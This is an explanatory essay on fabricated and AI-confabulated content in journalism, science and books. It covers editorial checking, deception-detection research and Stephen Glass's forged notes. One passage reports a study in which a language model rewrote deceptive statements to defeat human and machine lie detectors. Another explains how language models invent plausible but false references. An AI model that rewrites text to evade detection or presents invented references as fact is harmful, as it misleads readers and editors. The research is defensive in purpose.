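# What cues expose fabricated content and why editorial checks miss them

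## What fabrication and confabulation are, and what editors check

Published articles, scientific papers and nonfiction books sometimes contain people, quotations, data or references that do not exist. Either a writer made them up, or a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produced them and a writer passed them on. Many of these texts had gone through review before publication, often by competent people who did what they had agreed to do.

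*Time* magazine had a research department to make sure, before publication, that every printed word was verifiable. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, one of its checkers, working on a profile of the management consultant Peter Drucker, asked him what kind of dog he had. Drucker owned a senile, half-blind, lame beagle but described it simply as a "hunting dog", and the checker wrote that down. The profile's writer then changed this to a "ferocious German Shepherd", so the invented detail entered the story after the checker had recorded Drucker's answer.

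### Fabrication, confabulation, error and plagiarism

The German shepherd is a fabrication, meaning content that a person invents and presents as fact, knowing it to be false. Official definitions can be narrower. The Office of Research Integrity (2024), which oversees research funded by the US Public Health Service, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". It defines falsification separately, as altering or omitting real data so that the record misrepresents the research. Under these definitions, the German shepherd is arguably a falsification, since there was a real dog.

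*A family of falsehoods* (Finneman and Thomas, 2018) cites Lasorsa and Dai's list of seven kinds of deception in journalism. Five involve inventing a whole event, particular facts, a source, a quotation, or the reporter's presence at the place named at the top of the story. The other two, plagiarism and undisclosed bylines, concern whose work it is. The list helps anyone checking a story because each kind of invention calls for different evidence. A phone call may confirm that a source exists, but confirming a quotation takes a recording, and confirming where the reporter was takes perhaps a hotel bill.

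Confabulation, more commonly called "hallucination", is false detail that a language model presents as fact. NIST, the US standards agency, chose "confabulation" for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), noting a complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. NIST also uses the term for output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements. In published text, the problem is usually an invented name, quotation or reference.

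The word implies no intent to deceive, but the person who decides to publish a false detail may have known it was false, suspected it and not checked, or had no idea. Someone who knows is fabricating, whatever produced the words. A finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The last term is useful for the second case, because the Office of Research Integrity defines it as acting "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". An author who pastes in a model's references without reading them, aware that models invent references, seems to fit that definition. It is less clear whether an invented reference counts as made-up "data or results".

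An honest error is a false statement that its author believes. The research rule excludes honest errors and differences of opinion from misconduct. Finneman and Thomas's definition of a media hoax similarly requires the sender to know that the content is false. Plagiarism is the use of another person's ideas, results or words without proper credit, and a plagiarised passage may be entirely true.

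These four leave different evidence. An honest error usually has a source, such as a misheard tape or a misread table, and a patient checker can trace the error back to it. Plagiarism leaves an earlier text that matches. Fabricated content lacks the records that should support it, and the fabricator, who knows this, can forge notes or steer people away from looking. (Under the research rule, if a researcher claims to have the records but refuses to hand them over, that counts as evidence against the researcher.) Confabulated content also lacks records, but nobody is trying to hide that, so a single search may be enough to reveal it. However, a writer who doesn't know that a quotation is false will defend it sincerely, so an editor watching for signs of evasion will see none.

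A language model builds text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software adds one to the text, usually a likely one. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing, so the output, as NIST explains, approximates the statistical distribution of that writing. Suppose the text so far calls for a reference on sleep and memory. A surname common among sleep researchers is likely, then a recent year, then a title with "consolidation" in it, then the name of a journal that prints such papers. Each piece is plausible given the pieces before it, but the whole may describe a paper that nobody wrote. If a real paper appeared often in the training text, the same procedure tends to reproduce its reference correctly, and a reader may not be able to tell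 from the wording whether a reference is real. NIST considers the problem most relevant to long, open-ended answers and to subjects that need expertise, and most articles and papers fit that description. A search tool lets a model look up a reference first, but the model still composes the sentence in the same way, and ordinary training may make it more likely to guess than to state that it lacks the answer.

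### Text cues and outside checks

There are broadly two ways to catch an invented detail. One is to look for cues, which are observable features that are more common in invented content than in true content, or the reverse. A text cue is one that a reader can find in the text alone, such as word choice, density of detail, or a character who is 34 on one page and 37 on another. The other way is an outside check, which compares the text with something beyond it, such as a database, a recording, a place, or the person quoted.

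Outside checks depend on verifiable details, which are details that someone other than the author could confirm or refute. A checker can do almost nothing with "a retired teacher in Ohio" but much more with a full name, a school and a town. For references, an existence check determines whether the cited source exists, and a support check determines whether it says what the author cites it for. A real paper about something else passes the existence check but fails the support check, which takes far longer because somebody has to read the paper.

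Text cues are comparatively easy to check, but they can easily be confused with style. If invented stories have more adjectives than true ones, perhaps their writers use more adjectives in all their work, or write for magazines that prefer descriptive prose. A matched-author comparison addresses this problem by examining true and fabricated texts by one writer for one outlet, so that style and genre stay fixed.

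### What each gatekeeper compares the text with

A gatekeeper is anyone who must approve a text before it is published, such as an editor, fact-checker, peer reviewer or publisher. "Checked" means very different things depending on which of them did the checking, and the most informative question to ask about any of them is what they compared the text with.

A line editor goes through a manuscript sentence by sentence for clarity, structure and tone, and a copy editor then checks grammar and house style. Both compare the text mainly with itself and with their own sense of what is plausible. They will notice that a date in chapter two contradicts one in chapter nine, but they have no particular reason to notice that the supposed speaker of a well-written quotation never said it. More editing of the same kind does not help much. Rosenbaum (2026) reports in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then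 found to my alarm* that his book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up.

In magazine fact-checking, the checker is someone who had no part in reporting or shaping the story. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) describes how the checker goes through the piece line by line and compares each claim with the journalist's source material, sometimes interviewing people again or finding new sources. The writer prepares for this by annotating the draft with footnotes that lead back to documents, recordings and phone numbers. At *The New Yorker*, checkers receive all of the writer's reporting materials, including the full list of named and unnamed sources, the staff writer Jonathan Blitzer told the Columbia Journalism Review. *Discover* magazine allowed three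 to four hours to check a 235-word item and up to 25 hours for a 3,100-word feature.

At its most thorough, fact-checking tests a story against sources independent of the writer. The head of the *New Yorker*'s checking department told the Columbia Journalism Review that, for an article on the Church of Scientology, a checker compiled 938 questions, and the church's representatives came to the office with 47 binders and four lawyers and spent a day going through them. Few stories are checked this thoroughly, and practice varies even among magazines with checkers. Borel and colleagues found that some want checkers to do original reporting, while others prefer them to use the sources the journalist provides. When checkers use the journalist's sources, much of the material they compare the story with comes from the journalist. This works for catching slips but does little to stop a writer who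 has forged the notes.

Quotations are another weak point. The obvious way to check one is to read it to the person who supposedly said it. Some outlets allow this, but at others it could get a checker fired, because many journalists think sources should not see or shape copy before publication. Nineteen of the editors Borel and colleagues interviewed said they let nobody share unpublished material with sources during a check, though a few of them made exceptions. When checkers can't read out a quotation, they paraphrase it. Heidi Schultz, who checked facts at *National Geographic*, complained that the source may then answer a different question from the one the checker needed to settle.

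After a fabrication scandal at the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Lucas Graves of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism said in an article carried by the Bangor Daily News that fact-checkers often lack the time to go back to sources. He said their checks can spot inaccuracies but are not designed to catch deliberate fabrication, and he did not think they should be, because outright fabrication is so rare. He favoured routinely contacting some sources after publication, even when nobody has objected, because few people complain unprompted.

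**Newspaper editing.** Most newspapers, and most websites that publish short news, have no separate checkers. The reporter is responsible for the facts. Editors then read the story for doubtful claims and gaps in the sourcing, and a copy desk, if there still is one, may check spellings, statistics and place names against written sources. Copy editors do not usually phone people. Many editors on this system told Borel and colleagues that they used a "sniff test" or "gut check", meaning they looked into a claim only if it sounded wrong to them.

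Editors first compare the story with their own expectations, and I think this is the part of ordinary editing that confabulation is most likely to pass.

Editors who judge a claim by whether it sounds plausible can miss fabrications that do. Language models are built to produce likely text, so their fabrications often pass this check. A human fabricator who knows the editor's tastes has a similar advantage.

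This lighter system is common. When Borel and colleagues surveyed outlets that cover science, 34 percent gave the work to dedicated fact-checkers, 15 percent gave it to copy editors, and roughly half left it to writers, editors or both. Editors at only 79 of the 247 outlets they approached replied. Those who care about checking may have been more likely to reply, so the true share with dedicated checkers may well be lower. A magazine can also use both systems at once. According to an older account in the Columbia Journalism Review, *Wired* checked its print stories against transcripts and recordings but did not fact-check most of what it published only online.

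In peer review, the editor of a scientific journal sends a manuscript to typically two or three researchers in the same field. They judge whether the methods could answer the question, whether the analysis is sound and whether the conclusions follow. They also check that the paper is consistent with itself and with what they know of the field. Some journals ask authors to deposit their data, and a reviewer who opens the file can check much more, but reviewers are mostly unpaid and short of time, and they do not visit the laboratory. They seldom look up references they don't recognise.

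Checking a paper's data against the original research records would expose invented data, but this normally happens only after someone makes an allegation. Under the Office of Research Integrity's rule, a university that opens a misconduct inquiry must secure the research records, which can include raw data and laboratory notebooks. If the case proceeds to a full investigation, the university must interview the accused researcher and any available witnesses identified as having relevant information. It has 180 days to complete the investigation before it needs to request an extension. A peer reviewer, by contrast, works from the manuscript and has perhaps a few weeks to assess it.

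**Book publishing.** Nonfiction books usually get less checking than magazine articles, though readers tend to assume they get more. Publishers have mostly relied on authors to guarantee their own facts, Publishers Weekly (2024) reported. Paul Bogaards, a longtime publicity executive at Knopf, points out in beSpacific's *Nonfiction Book Publishers Aren’t Remotely Ready for AI* that publishers' contracts do not oblige them to check anything. An author who wants a checker generally has to hire one, which costs $7,000 to $10,000 or more per book and can use up much of a modest advance.

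Instead, the publisher relies on a clause in which the author "represents and warrants" certain things, for instance that the book does not libel anyone. According to a guide from the publishers' association IBPA, the reason is that only the author can know whether these promises are true. In effect, the publisher takes the author's word. Some publishers now handle AI the same way. Coach House Books in Toronto asks its writers to be upfront about AI-generated material because its editorial director considers detection tools unreliable, according to McGrath (2026), in *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated*. Such a promise gives an honest author a reason to be careful, but it does little about a confabulated quotation that the author believes is real.

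### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

Any method of detecting fabrication, whether software or an editor's judgment, can miss fabricated items or flag true ones, so describing how well it works takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of fabricated items it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of true items it flags. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are fabricated, and it describes the texts rather than the method.

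Suppose an editor has ten articles, two of them fabricated. A test flags one of the fabricated articles and two of the eight true ones. Its hit rate is one half, its false-alarm rate is one quarter, and the base rate of fabrication is one fifth. Only one of the three flagged articles is fabricated. Graves's remark about rarity concerns the base rate. When that rate is very low, most of the articles a test flags can be true even if its false-alarm rate is small.

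## Experiments on telling true accounts from invented ones

In a typical lie-detection experiment, volunteers lie or tell the truth about, say, a film they have just watched, and other people judge, unaided, which they did. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges in total. On average the judges were right 54 percent of the time. About nine in ten groups of judges saw equal numbers of lies and truths, so they could have got 50 percent by guessing. On average, judges identified about 47 percent of the lies (the hit rate) and mistook about 39 percent of the truths for lies (the false-alarm rate).

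Few groups did much better than this. Of the 292 groups that had to choose between "lie" and "truth", the best averaged 73 percent correct and the worst 31 percent, and fewer than one in seven averaged above 60. Bond and DePaulo attributed nearly half of this variation to chance. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) write in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* that professionals who deal with liars for a living also do poorly.

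In some ways these judges had a harder job than editors do. The typical message lasted 52 seconds and came from a stranger. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had special training or aids such as a polygraph, and the judges could not call a source. The 54 percent figure therefore reflects first impressions, and an editor who makes outside checks should do far better.

Some of the variations they examined bear directly on written work. Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard or watched the speaker, and better than those who saw only silent video. When the speaker had had time to plan, as the writer of a published article nearly always has, judges were slightly worse at telling lies from truths and found the message slightly more believable. Judges with some earlier exposure to the speaker got 56 percent right, compared with 52 percent for those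 with none, but across the literature they were also slightly more inclined to believe the speaker. An editor who has handled a writer's work for years may well judge that writer's honesty more accurately but also be more inclined to believe them.

### Why readers do not suspect

Judges called about 57 percent of the messages truthful, even though they knew from the task that some speakers might be lying. Magazine readers get no such warning. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people ordinarily accept what others tell them without considering whether it is true. They start to wonder only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a self-contradiction, a conflict with a known fact, or a tip from a third party. If the prompt is weak, they go back to believing. On this account, people usually uncover a lie afterwards, from evidence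 or a confession, and seldom from the liar's manner.

This fits editing fairly well. An invented scene gives an editor no reason to doubt it if it is consistent with itself and with what the editor already believes. The supposed source would be best placed to object, but may not exist.

Levine regards believing by default as sensible, because most people are honest most of the time. A reader who believes everything scores 50 percent in a laboratory where half the messages are lies. If one article in a hundred is fabricated, the same reader misses every fabrication but is still right about 99 percent of articles, while Bond and DePaulo's average judge, who doubts 39 percent of truths, is right about only 61 percent. Judges would probably become less suspicious if they met fewer lies, so the real gap may be smaller. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes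 Bond and DePaulo's data to address the problem that experiments almost always use half lies and half truths.

Bond and DePaulo offer a more social explanation, that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because doing so implies that the person who made it is a liar. In one study they cite, students rated 555 personality traits and ranked being a liar as the least desirable. An editor who asks a colleague to prove that a source exists can seem to be making this accusation, even if she means it as a routine question.

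### How weak the cues are

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond compared the behaviour that makes people look deceptive with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying. They concluded that judges do poorly mainly because the real cues are faint, and that they seldom rely on the wrong ones. Some false beliefs about lying are still common. Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact, although research shows that they don't.

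Psychologists express the strength of a cue as an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between the cue's average in lies and its average in truths, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the cue ordinarily varies from statement to statement. *Cues to Deception* (2003), by DePaulo and colleagues, pooled the research on what liars do differently from truth tellers. Verschuere and colleagues report that its median *d* across 88 cues was 0.10, which means that liars and truth tellers overlap by 96 percent on a typical cue.

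If the scores of liars and truth tellers form two bell curves of equal width, and half the statements are lies, a reader using the best possible dividing line would sort 52 percent of statements correctly with a *d* of 0.10, 60 percent with a *d* of 0.5, and 69 percent with a *d* of 1. Effect sizes in this field are easy to misread because researchers divide by different measures of variation. Bond and DePaulo give a *d* of about 0.40 for their judges' accuracy, larger than most effects in social psychology, but much of that comes from dividing by the variation among judges. On a measure that compares how honest lies and truths appear, the gap was 0.24, which they calculate allows at most 55 percent correct.

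*Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch and colleagues, 2015) is the most relevant synthesis for text. It covers 44 data sets, with nearly 12,000 accounts, in which computer programs counted particular kinds of words. The effect sizes below are closely related to *d*, and the last column applies the bell-curve calculation to them.

| What the program counted | More common in | Effect size | Best accuracy from this cue alone |
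|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | True accounts | 0.48 | 59% |
| Anger words | Deceptive accounts | 0.27 | 55% |
| Total words | True accounts | 0.24 | 55% |
| "But", "except", "without" | True accounts | 0.24 | 55% |
| Words about hearing | True accounts | 0.17 | 53% |
| Negations | Deceptive accounts | 0.15 | 53% |
| First-person pronouns | True accounts | 0.14 | 53% |
| Verbs of motion | Deceptive accounts | 0.09 | 52% |
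| Words for time and place | Neither | No reliable difference | – |

The average effects for several of these cues are unlikely to be due to chance, but the cues are still of little use for judging a single article. Results also varied widely between studies. Truth tellers used more words overall, but the effects in individual studies ranged from 1.43 in that direction to 1.25 in the opposite one, so in at least one experiment the liars wrote far more.

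### What each theory tells a reader to look for

Reality monitoring began as a theory of how people tell their own memories from things they have imagined. A memory of a real event tends to include more of what the person saw and heard, and where and when it happened. This suggests checking other people's accounts for sensory detail and a clear setting in time and space. The word counts give this idea little support, apart from the small effect for hearing. This may be partly because a program can count "Friday" and "kitchen" but has trouble detecting whether a scene is coherently set in a particular place. Hauch and colleagues note that newer studies with human scorers do find such differences.

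Psychologists developed criteria-based content analysis to assess children's testimony in cases of alleged sexual abuse, and later extended it to other witnesses. A trained scorer checks a statement for features that truth tellers are more likely to include, such as plentiful detail, unexpected complications, spontaneous corrections and admissions of not remembering. The reasoning is that liars want to appear credible, so they avoid anything that looks like a weakness. In an article, the equivalent might be an interview that nearly fell through, or a witness who was unsure of the date. But the method suits raw testimony much better than finished prose, because editors often cut such details from honest pieces, and a published feature rarely contains a spontaneous correction, whether it is true or invented.

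According to cognitive load theory, lying is hard because a liar has to invent the story, keep it consistent and watch the listener at the same time, which should leave less capacity for complicated language. The theory predicts shorter and simpler accounts, with a narrower vocabulary and fewer words such as "except", which draw distinctions that the liar must then keep track of. The largest effects in the table roughly fit this prediction. It is doubtful that they carry over to journalism, since a writer at a desk has days to invent and revise, and nobody is watching.

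Interviewers have tried to widen the difference between true and invented accounts by making the task harder, such as by asking people to tell their story backwards. *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?* reports a replication that did not find that this helped. In one of its experiments, truth tellers gave more detailed and more plausible accounts than liars, but reversing the order did not increase the difference.

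The verifiability approach assumes a more strategic liar, who knows that detail makes a story convincing but also that someone can check a name or an address. Liars are therefore expected to supply details that nobody can check, such as the colour of the sky, and truth tellers to include more verifiable ones. A reader following this approach would count the specifics in a piece that somebody else could confirm, and would worry about a vivid scene that has none.

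Of these theories, the verifiability approach is the most useful to a fact-checker, because the details a reader counts are also the ones to check. But it assumes that the writer expects checks. A reporter who has learned that nobody at the paper phones sources has less reason to leave out an invented source's surname, and fear of discovery doesn't restrain a language model at all. A confabulated reference may consist almost entirely of verifiable details, such as an author, title, journal and year, so it would look truthful under this approach until somebody looked it up.

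### Judging by detail alone

Verschuere and colleagues tested whether people could better tell true statements from invented ones by relying on a single cue. They told judges to use only the best cue, which in most of the studies was how detailed the statement was, rather than training them to weigh dozens of weak ones.

In the first study, 39 students read handwritten alibis, some true and some false, and rated either how deceptive or how verifiable each one was. The deception ratings barely differed between true and false alibis, while the verifiability ratings differed a good deal. The researchers then registered their predictions in advance and repeated the experiment online with 338 people, adding a group that rated only richness of detail. On a scale from −100 to 100, this group gave honest statements an average of 37 and deceptive ones 15. People who judged honesty directly gave honest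 statements 27 and deceptive ones 25, even though they could earn money for being accurate.

To classify each statement as true or invented, the researchers averaged all the judges' ratings of it and applied the cut-off that worked best in one study to the other. Ratings of detail classified 65 to 67 percent of statements correctly and ratings of verifiability 69 to 70 percent, compared with 50 to 52 percent for direct judgments of honesty. Averaging across judges removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so a single editor would probably be less accurate.

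The effect appeared again with German interview transcripts, even when judges knew that the purpose was to catch liars. In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face, rated the detail in their answers from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored six or more. They correctly judged 91 percent of the truth tellers and 67 percent of the liars, which is impressive for such a simple rule, though there were only 21 liars. The choice of cue also matters, since judges' ratings of how much a speaker looked away hardly separated lies from truths.

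The last two experiments compared detail alone with several cues that included detail. Detail alone did better in both, by 59 percent to 54 and by 66 to 59. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, revisited both comparisons and could confirm only the second. For the first, they obtained 62.4 percent with detail alone and 64.2 percent with several cues. So there is decent evidence that rating detail works better than asking oneself "is this a lie?", but weaker evidence that extra cues do harm.

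This rule is also difficult to apply to published work. In the experiments, liars and truth tellers answered much the same question, so an answer with little detail stood out. News briefs have little detail because they are short, while magazine features have a lot because magazines pay for it, so a cut-off that works on alibis will not work on both. Successful fabricators may also be unusually good at detail, whereas the laboratory volunteers were ordinary people with no particular gift for it. Language studies of real fabricators, such as the magazine writer Stephen Glass, can at least compare an author's invented work with their true work.

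### Reasons to doubt the cues

Some of the cues may be weaker than they look, or may not work at all. Researchers are less likely to write up a study that finds nothing, and journals are less likely to accept it, so the published record leans towards positive results. Deception research is especially prone to this bias because it is easy to test many cues at once. A team that measures 79 cues on texts where none of them works can expect about four to pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck. If the team reports only those four, the results look like discoveries. Seven of the 44 data sets in Hauch's synthesis came from studies that had reported only their significant findings.

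A few results from DePaulo's 2003 review fit the pattern one would expect if small literatures exaggerate effects. Being uncooperative had one of the larger effects, a *d* of 0.66, based on three studies. Admitting a lack of memory had an effect of 0.42, based on five. Response length, measured in 49 studies, had an effect of 0.03. These are only a few of the cues reviewed, and small literatures can be right, but a reader should probably discount a large effect that rests on a handful of small experiments. Estimates of human accuracy have also shrunk. Earlier reviews of ratings on a scale, including one of 16 studies and another of seven, gave average or typical effects between 0.86 and 1.14. Bond and DePaulo later found an effect of about 0.35 across 107 groups of judges who used such scales.

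Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, question whether text carries any reliable signal of deception. They suspected that earlier successes came from the way researchers had collected the data. If the honest hotel reviews come from a website and the fake ones from paid volunteers, a program can learn to distinguish the two sources without learning to detect deception. So they asked people to write arguments for a given statement, in German or English, and to report what they really believed. A text counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's own belief, whether or not the statement was true.

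In these texts, the usual cues had almost no correlation with deception. Some cues worked weakly in other English collections, but a different set worked in each. Computer models that had done well on other texts performed close to chance on these. When prompted directly, large language models tended to label most of the texts truthful, and their explanations often relied on whether the facts were correct.

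This is good evidence against a universal vocabulary of lying. It is weaker evidence against the idea that invented *events* differ from remembered ones, because someone arguing a point of general fact has no scene to describe or memory to draw on. A reality-monitoring researcher would expect little difference between true and false texts of this kind.

The study's definition of deception also matters for machine confabulation. A journalist who believes a chatbot's invented quotation and repeats it in an article is not being deceitful, so even a perfect detector of deceit would miss the fabrication. The detector would also flag a writer who asserted something true without believing it.

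A fabricated article may also be only partly invented. The German shepherd in *Time*, for example, was a single false detail. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) studied such mixed accounts in *When lies are mostly truthful*. More than a thousand people wrote a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a job interview or a car accident. They also wrote a version with lies that would bring them some advantage, then marked the false parts. Unlike most deception studies, this one comes close to a matched-author comparison, because each person wrote both versions about the same event.

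A language model trained on the task told the two versions apart 64 percent of the time. About two-thirds of a typical deceptive account was true. The false third came largely from the writers' own past experience, and the wording of the two versions differed very little. This is a particular problem for reality monitoring, because someone who moves a real conversation to another year or gives it to a different speaker keeps all the sights and sounds of the original. An editor also can't tell from a verdict on the whole account which sentence to check.

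Finally, anyone can alter the cues in a text by rewriting it. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, had a language model rewrite deceptive statements to make them seem truthful. When the model tailored its changes to whoever would judge the statements, people or software, human judgments fell to chance and machine classifiers were right only 51 percent of the time. When the changes were not matched to the judge, the classifiers were right 63 to 78 percent of the time, and people who rated detail also did better than chance. Rewriting does much less against outside checks, such as phoning a source, because an invented source still cannot be reached.

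### Searching for rare fabrications

Suppose a publisher had a text test about as good as the better panel results, with a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, and ran it on 1,000 articles, of which 10 were fabricated. The 1 percent base rate is illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate for any real publication.

The test flags 7 of the 10 fabricated articles (70 percent) and 297 of the 990 true ones (30 percent). Only 7 of the 304 flagged articles are fabricated, so a flag raises the chance that an article is fabricated from 1 percent to a little over 2 percent. The other 696 articles pass, including 3 fabricated ones, so a pass lowers that chance to about 0.4 percent.

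In a laboratory where half the texts are lies, 70 percent of the same test's flags would be right. The test is no less accurate at the publisher's office, but there it wrongly flags 30 percent of a much larger share of true articles. With 99 true articles for every fabricated one, that is about 30 false alarms per fabricated article.

At the rates of Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges, about 1 percent of flags would be right, which is hardly better than choosing articles at random. The four interviewers who rated detail face to face would do best. Around 7 percent of their flags would be right, mainly because they wrongly doubted so few honest people, but this generously assumes that their rates would hold up on articles.

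How much these false alarms matter depends on what the editor does after a flag. If she looks up one reference or calls one source for each flagged article, the 304 checks may be tolerable and could catch seven fabrications. If each flag leads to an accusation, 297 honest writers will be accused of fabrication. A test with a 70 percent hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.7 percent, or 7 of the 990 true articles, for half of its flags to be right.

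## Stephen Glass at The New Republic, 1995–1998

Stephen Glass joined *The New Republic*, a political magazine in Washington, in September 1995. According to *In re Glass* (2014), the California Supreme Court ruling that kept him from practising law in that state, he began inventing material in June 1996, starting with a quotation in which an unnamed source compared a congressman to an elementary-school hall monitor. He was making up entire articles by May 1998, when the magazine's editor, Charles Lane, fired him. He later testified that "all but a handful" of his 42 articles for the magazine contained fabrications.

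In *Stephen Glass*, a 2003 CBS News interview, Glass described how he got readers to believe his fabrications. A story might open with a true fact, move to a partly true one, then to a mostly invented one, and end with "a complete whopper". Readers who had accepted the earlier claims tended to accept the fabrication as well.

### Forged notes

Glass had been a fact-checker at *The New Republic*. Rosin, a colleague and close friend of his at the time, writes in *Hello, My Name Is Stephen Glass, and I’m Sorry* (2014) that he had headed the department. He therefore knew what a checker would compare his articles with. The American Prospect explains that the magazine's checkers compared quotations with the writer's notes and did not call the people quoted. Most magazines did the same, because people often try to take back the revealing things they have said.

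Glass forged his notes, filling pages with interviews he had never conducted and diagrams of meetings that had never taken place. Later he added fake business cards, newsletters and voicemail boxes. The method also worked at *Harper's*. iMediaEthics' *Harper's Issues its First Retraction* reports that he eventually admitted forging notes for an article there about telephone psychics, and that 71 percent of the article was false.

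Joseph Landau, who checked facts at *The New Republic*, testified that Glass had a superior reputation for accuracy among the checkers because his notes were thorough and he seemed forthcoming. Glass tended to leave checking to the last minute, so it was rushed and the two could not do it in person. When Glass couldn't verify something, he promised to telephone the source, and he soon came back with confirmation and new material. Landau took this as a sign that the checking worked.

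Comparing an article with its author's notes tests only whether the two agree. When an honest reporter has interviewed someone, the notes record what that person said, so a mismatch may reveal a slip of memory or a copying error. Glass invented both the article and the notes, so they would agree whether or not the events had happened. Comparing them more carefully would not have helped, and this kind of check almost never catches competent forgery.

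The check may even favour the forger. Real notes have gaps and illegible words, and some of the best quotations differ slightly from what the reporter remembered. A forger can write the notes to fit the article. If checkers judge writers by how well their notes support their stories, as Landau's testimony suggests they did, they can easily rate a forger above honest colleagues.

Calling a source is an independent check only if the checker makes the call and gets the number from somewhere other than the writer. Glass made some of the calls himself, or said he did. When Lane later demanded phone numbers, Glass gave him numbers for voicemail boxes that Glass had set up. Magazine checkers typically start with the writer's own list of sources and documents, according to WNYC Studios, and a dishonest writer can fake everything on it.

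The American Prospect argued that making sure quoted people exist matters more than reading their quotations back to them. After the scandal, Cox (1998), in the *Mother Jones* article *Half Full of It*, looked for two of the organisations Glass had written about. One was the Union of Concerned Santas and Easter Bunnies, supposedly founded by Richard Claus, a former shopping-mall Santa from South Carolina. Cox found nothing in the Lexis-Nexis news database or the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, and no phone listing for Claus in the state. A search for the other group, employees who objected to motivational posters, also found nothing. These checks are easy, but Cox had the benefit of hindsight, and *Mother Jones* had assigned Glass a story for the same issue.

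Glass's colleagues had reasons not to look for fabrication. Jason Zengerle, who checked "Hack Heaven", the article that ended Glass's career, told Poynter that catching him would have meant accusing one of only 10 or 15 colleagues of fraud. The stories also suited the magazine's outlook. Lane blames confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs, and cites an article that portrayed young Republicans as monsters. Cox argued in 1998 that Glass's characters were stereotypes his readers already believed in.

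Each round of editors' questions moved Glass's articles closer to what the editors found convincing, because he could invent the details they wanted, while an honest reporter may have to disappoint them. Rosin recalls reading a dull draft about a convention of Monica Lewinsky memorabilia, which had a funny line near the end about a sex doll. When she asked whether there were more details like that, Glass became animated and produced several, including a condom named after Lewinsky. He told her that "the normal editing process wound up directing the fabrications".

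### Complaints from the people he wrote about

Glass told CBS News that his articles drew few angry letters because fictional people don't write them. But he often placed his inventions among real people and in real buildings, so someone could object. "Spring Breakdown", from March 1997, described young conservatives drinking and taking drugs at a conference in Washington's Omni Shoreham Hotel. It mentioned an open minibar in one room, with its little bottles on the carpet. In May the magazine printed a letter, which Cox quotes, from the chairman of the American Conservative Union, who pointed out that no room at the hotel had a minibar at the time.

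One call to the hotel could have established whether the room had a minibar, whatever the chairman's motives for complaining. If it had none, the editors would have had reason to ask who else had been in the room. The missing minibar alone would not have proved that the whole scene was invented, since a reporter might mistake a small refrigerator for one.

Another reader wrote about "Taxis and the Meaning of Work", a 1996 cover story in which an older Black cab driver criticised young Black men and a young Black passenger later robbed another driver at knifepoint. She had guessed from the opening that a robbery was coming. The robbery was fictional, though she was objecting to the article's politics, and a predictable plot is only a weak sign of fabrication.

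The Los Angeles Times' *Court weighs granting disgraced journalist Stephen Glass law license* (2013) reports that the magazine initially stood behind Glass when subjects complained. When a representative of the actor Alec Baldwin denied that Baldwin had signed autographs on a campaign bus tour, Glass rejected the complaint in print, and the dispute seemed to end in his favour. Years later, in his application to the California bar, Glass admitted that he had invented material in that article. According to Rosin, Michael Kelly, the editor before Lane, wrote to a source who had challenged Glass's facts, accused the source of lying and demanded an apology.

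Most of the complaints about Glass's articles concerned facts that someone could look up, rather than tone or fairness. But people who come off badly in an article often complain, and an editor who gave in each time would publish very little. When an aggrieved subject disputed a story, editors usually believed a writer who had detailed notes, so Glass's forgeries protected him after publication too.

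### The exposure of "Hack Heaven"

"Hack Heaven", in the issue dated 18 May 1998, described how a 15-year-old named Ian Restil broke into the databases of a "big-time software firm" called Jukt Micronics. The firm then hired him through an agent who represented hackers. Adam Penenberg covered technology for Forbes Digital Tool, the website of *Forbes* magazine, and his editor wanted a follow-up. Penenberg told Robertson (1998), in *Shattered Glass at The New Republic*, that he at first assumed the story was true and that he had missed it. But it bothered him that he had never heard of anything in it, although this was his beat.

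He e-mailed hackers he trusted, and none knew of hacker agents or the hackers' conference in the article. *lies, damned lies, and fiction* (Penenberg, 1998) describes most of the searches that followed. Search engines turned up no website for Jukt Micronics. The software publishers' trade association could not help. California's tax board confirmed that the company had never paid taxes, and none of the state's 15 area codes had a listing for it. The California secretary of state's office had no record of it as a corporation, a limited liability company or a limited partnership. A Lexis-Nexis search found a single mention, in Glass's article.

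Penenberg and his colleagues then checked the rest of the story. Glass had written that officials in Nevada were running radio advertisements urging companies not to deal with hackers. The Las Vegas police, the highway patrol, the attorney general's office, four of the state's largest radio stations and the city editors of two newspapers knew nothing about the advertisements. The Justice Department, the FBI and the customs service had never heard of the "Center for Interstate Online Investigations". Glass had also written that twenty-one states were considering a "Uniform Computer Security Act", but the national conference that works on uniform state laws didn't know of it. No hacker the reporters could find had heard of the "National Assembly of Hackers", the supposed sponsor of the hackers' conference in the story.

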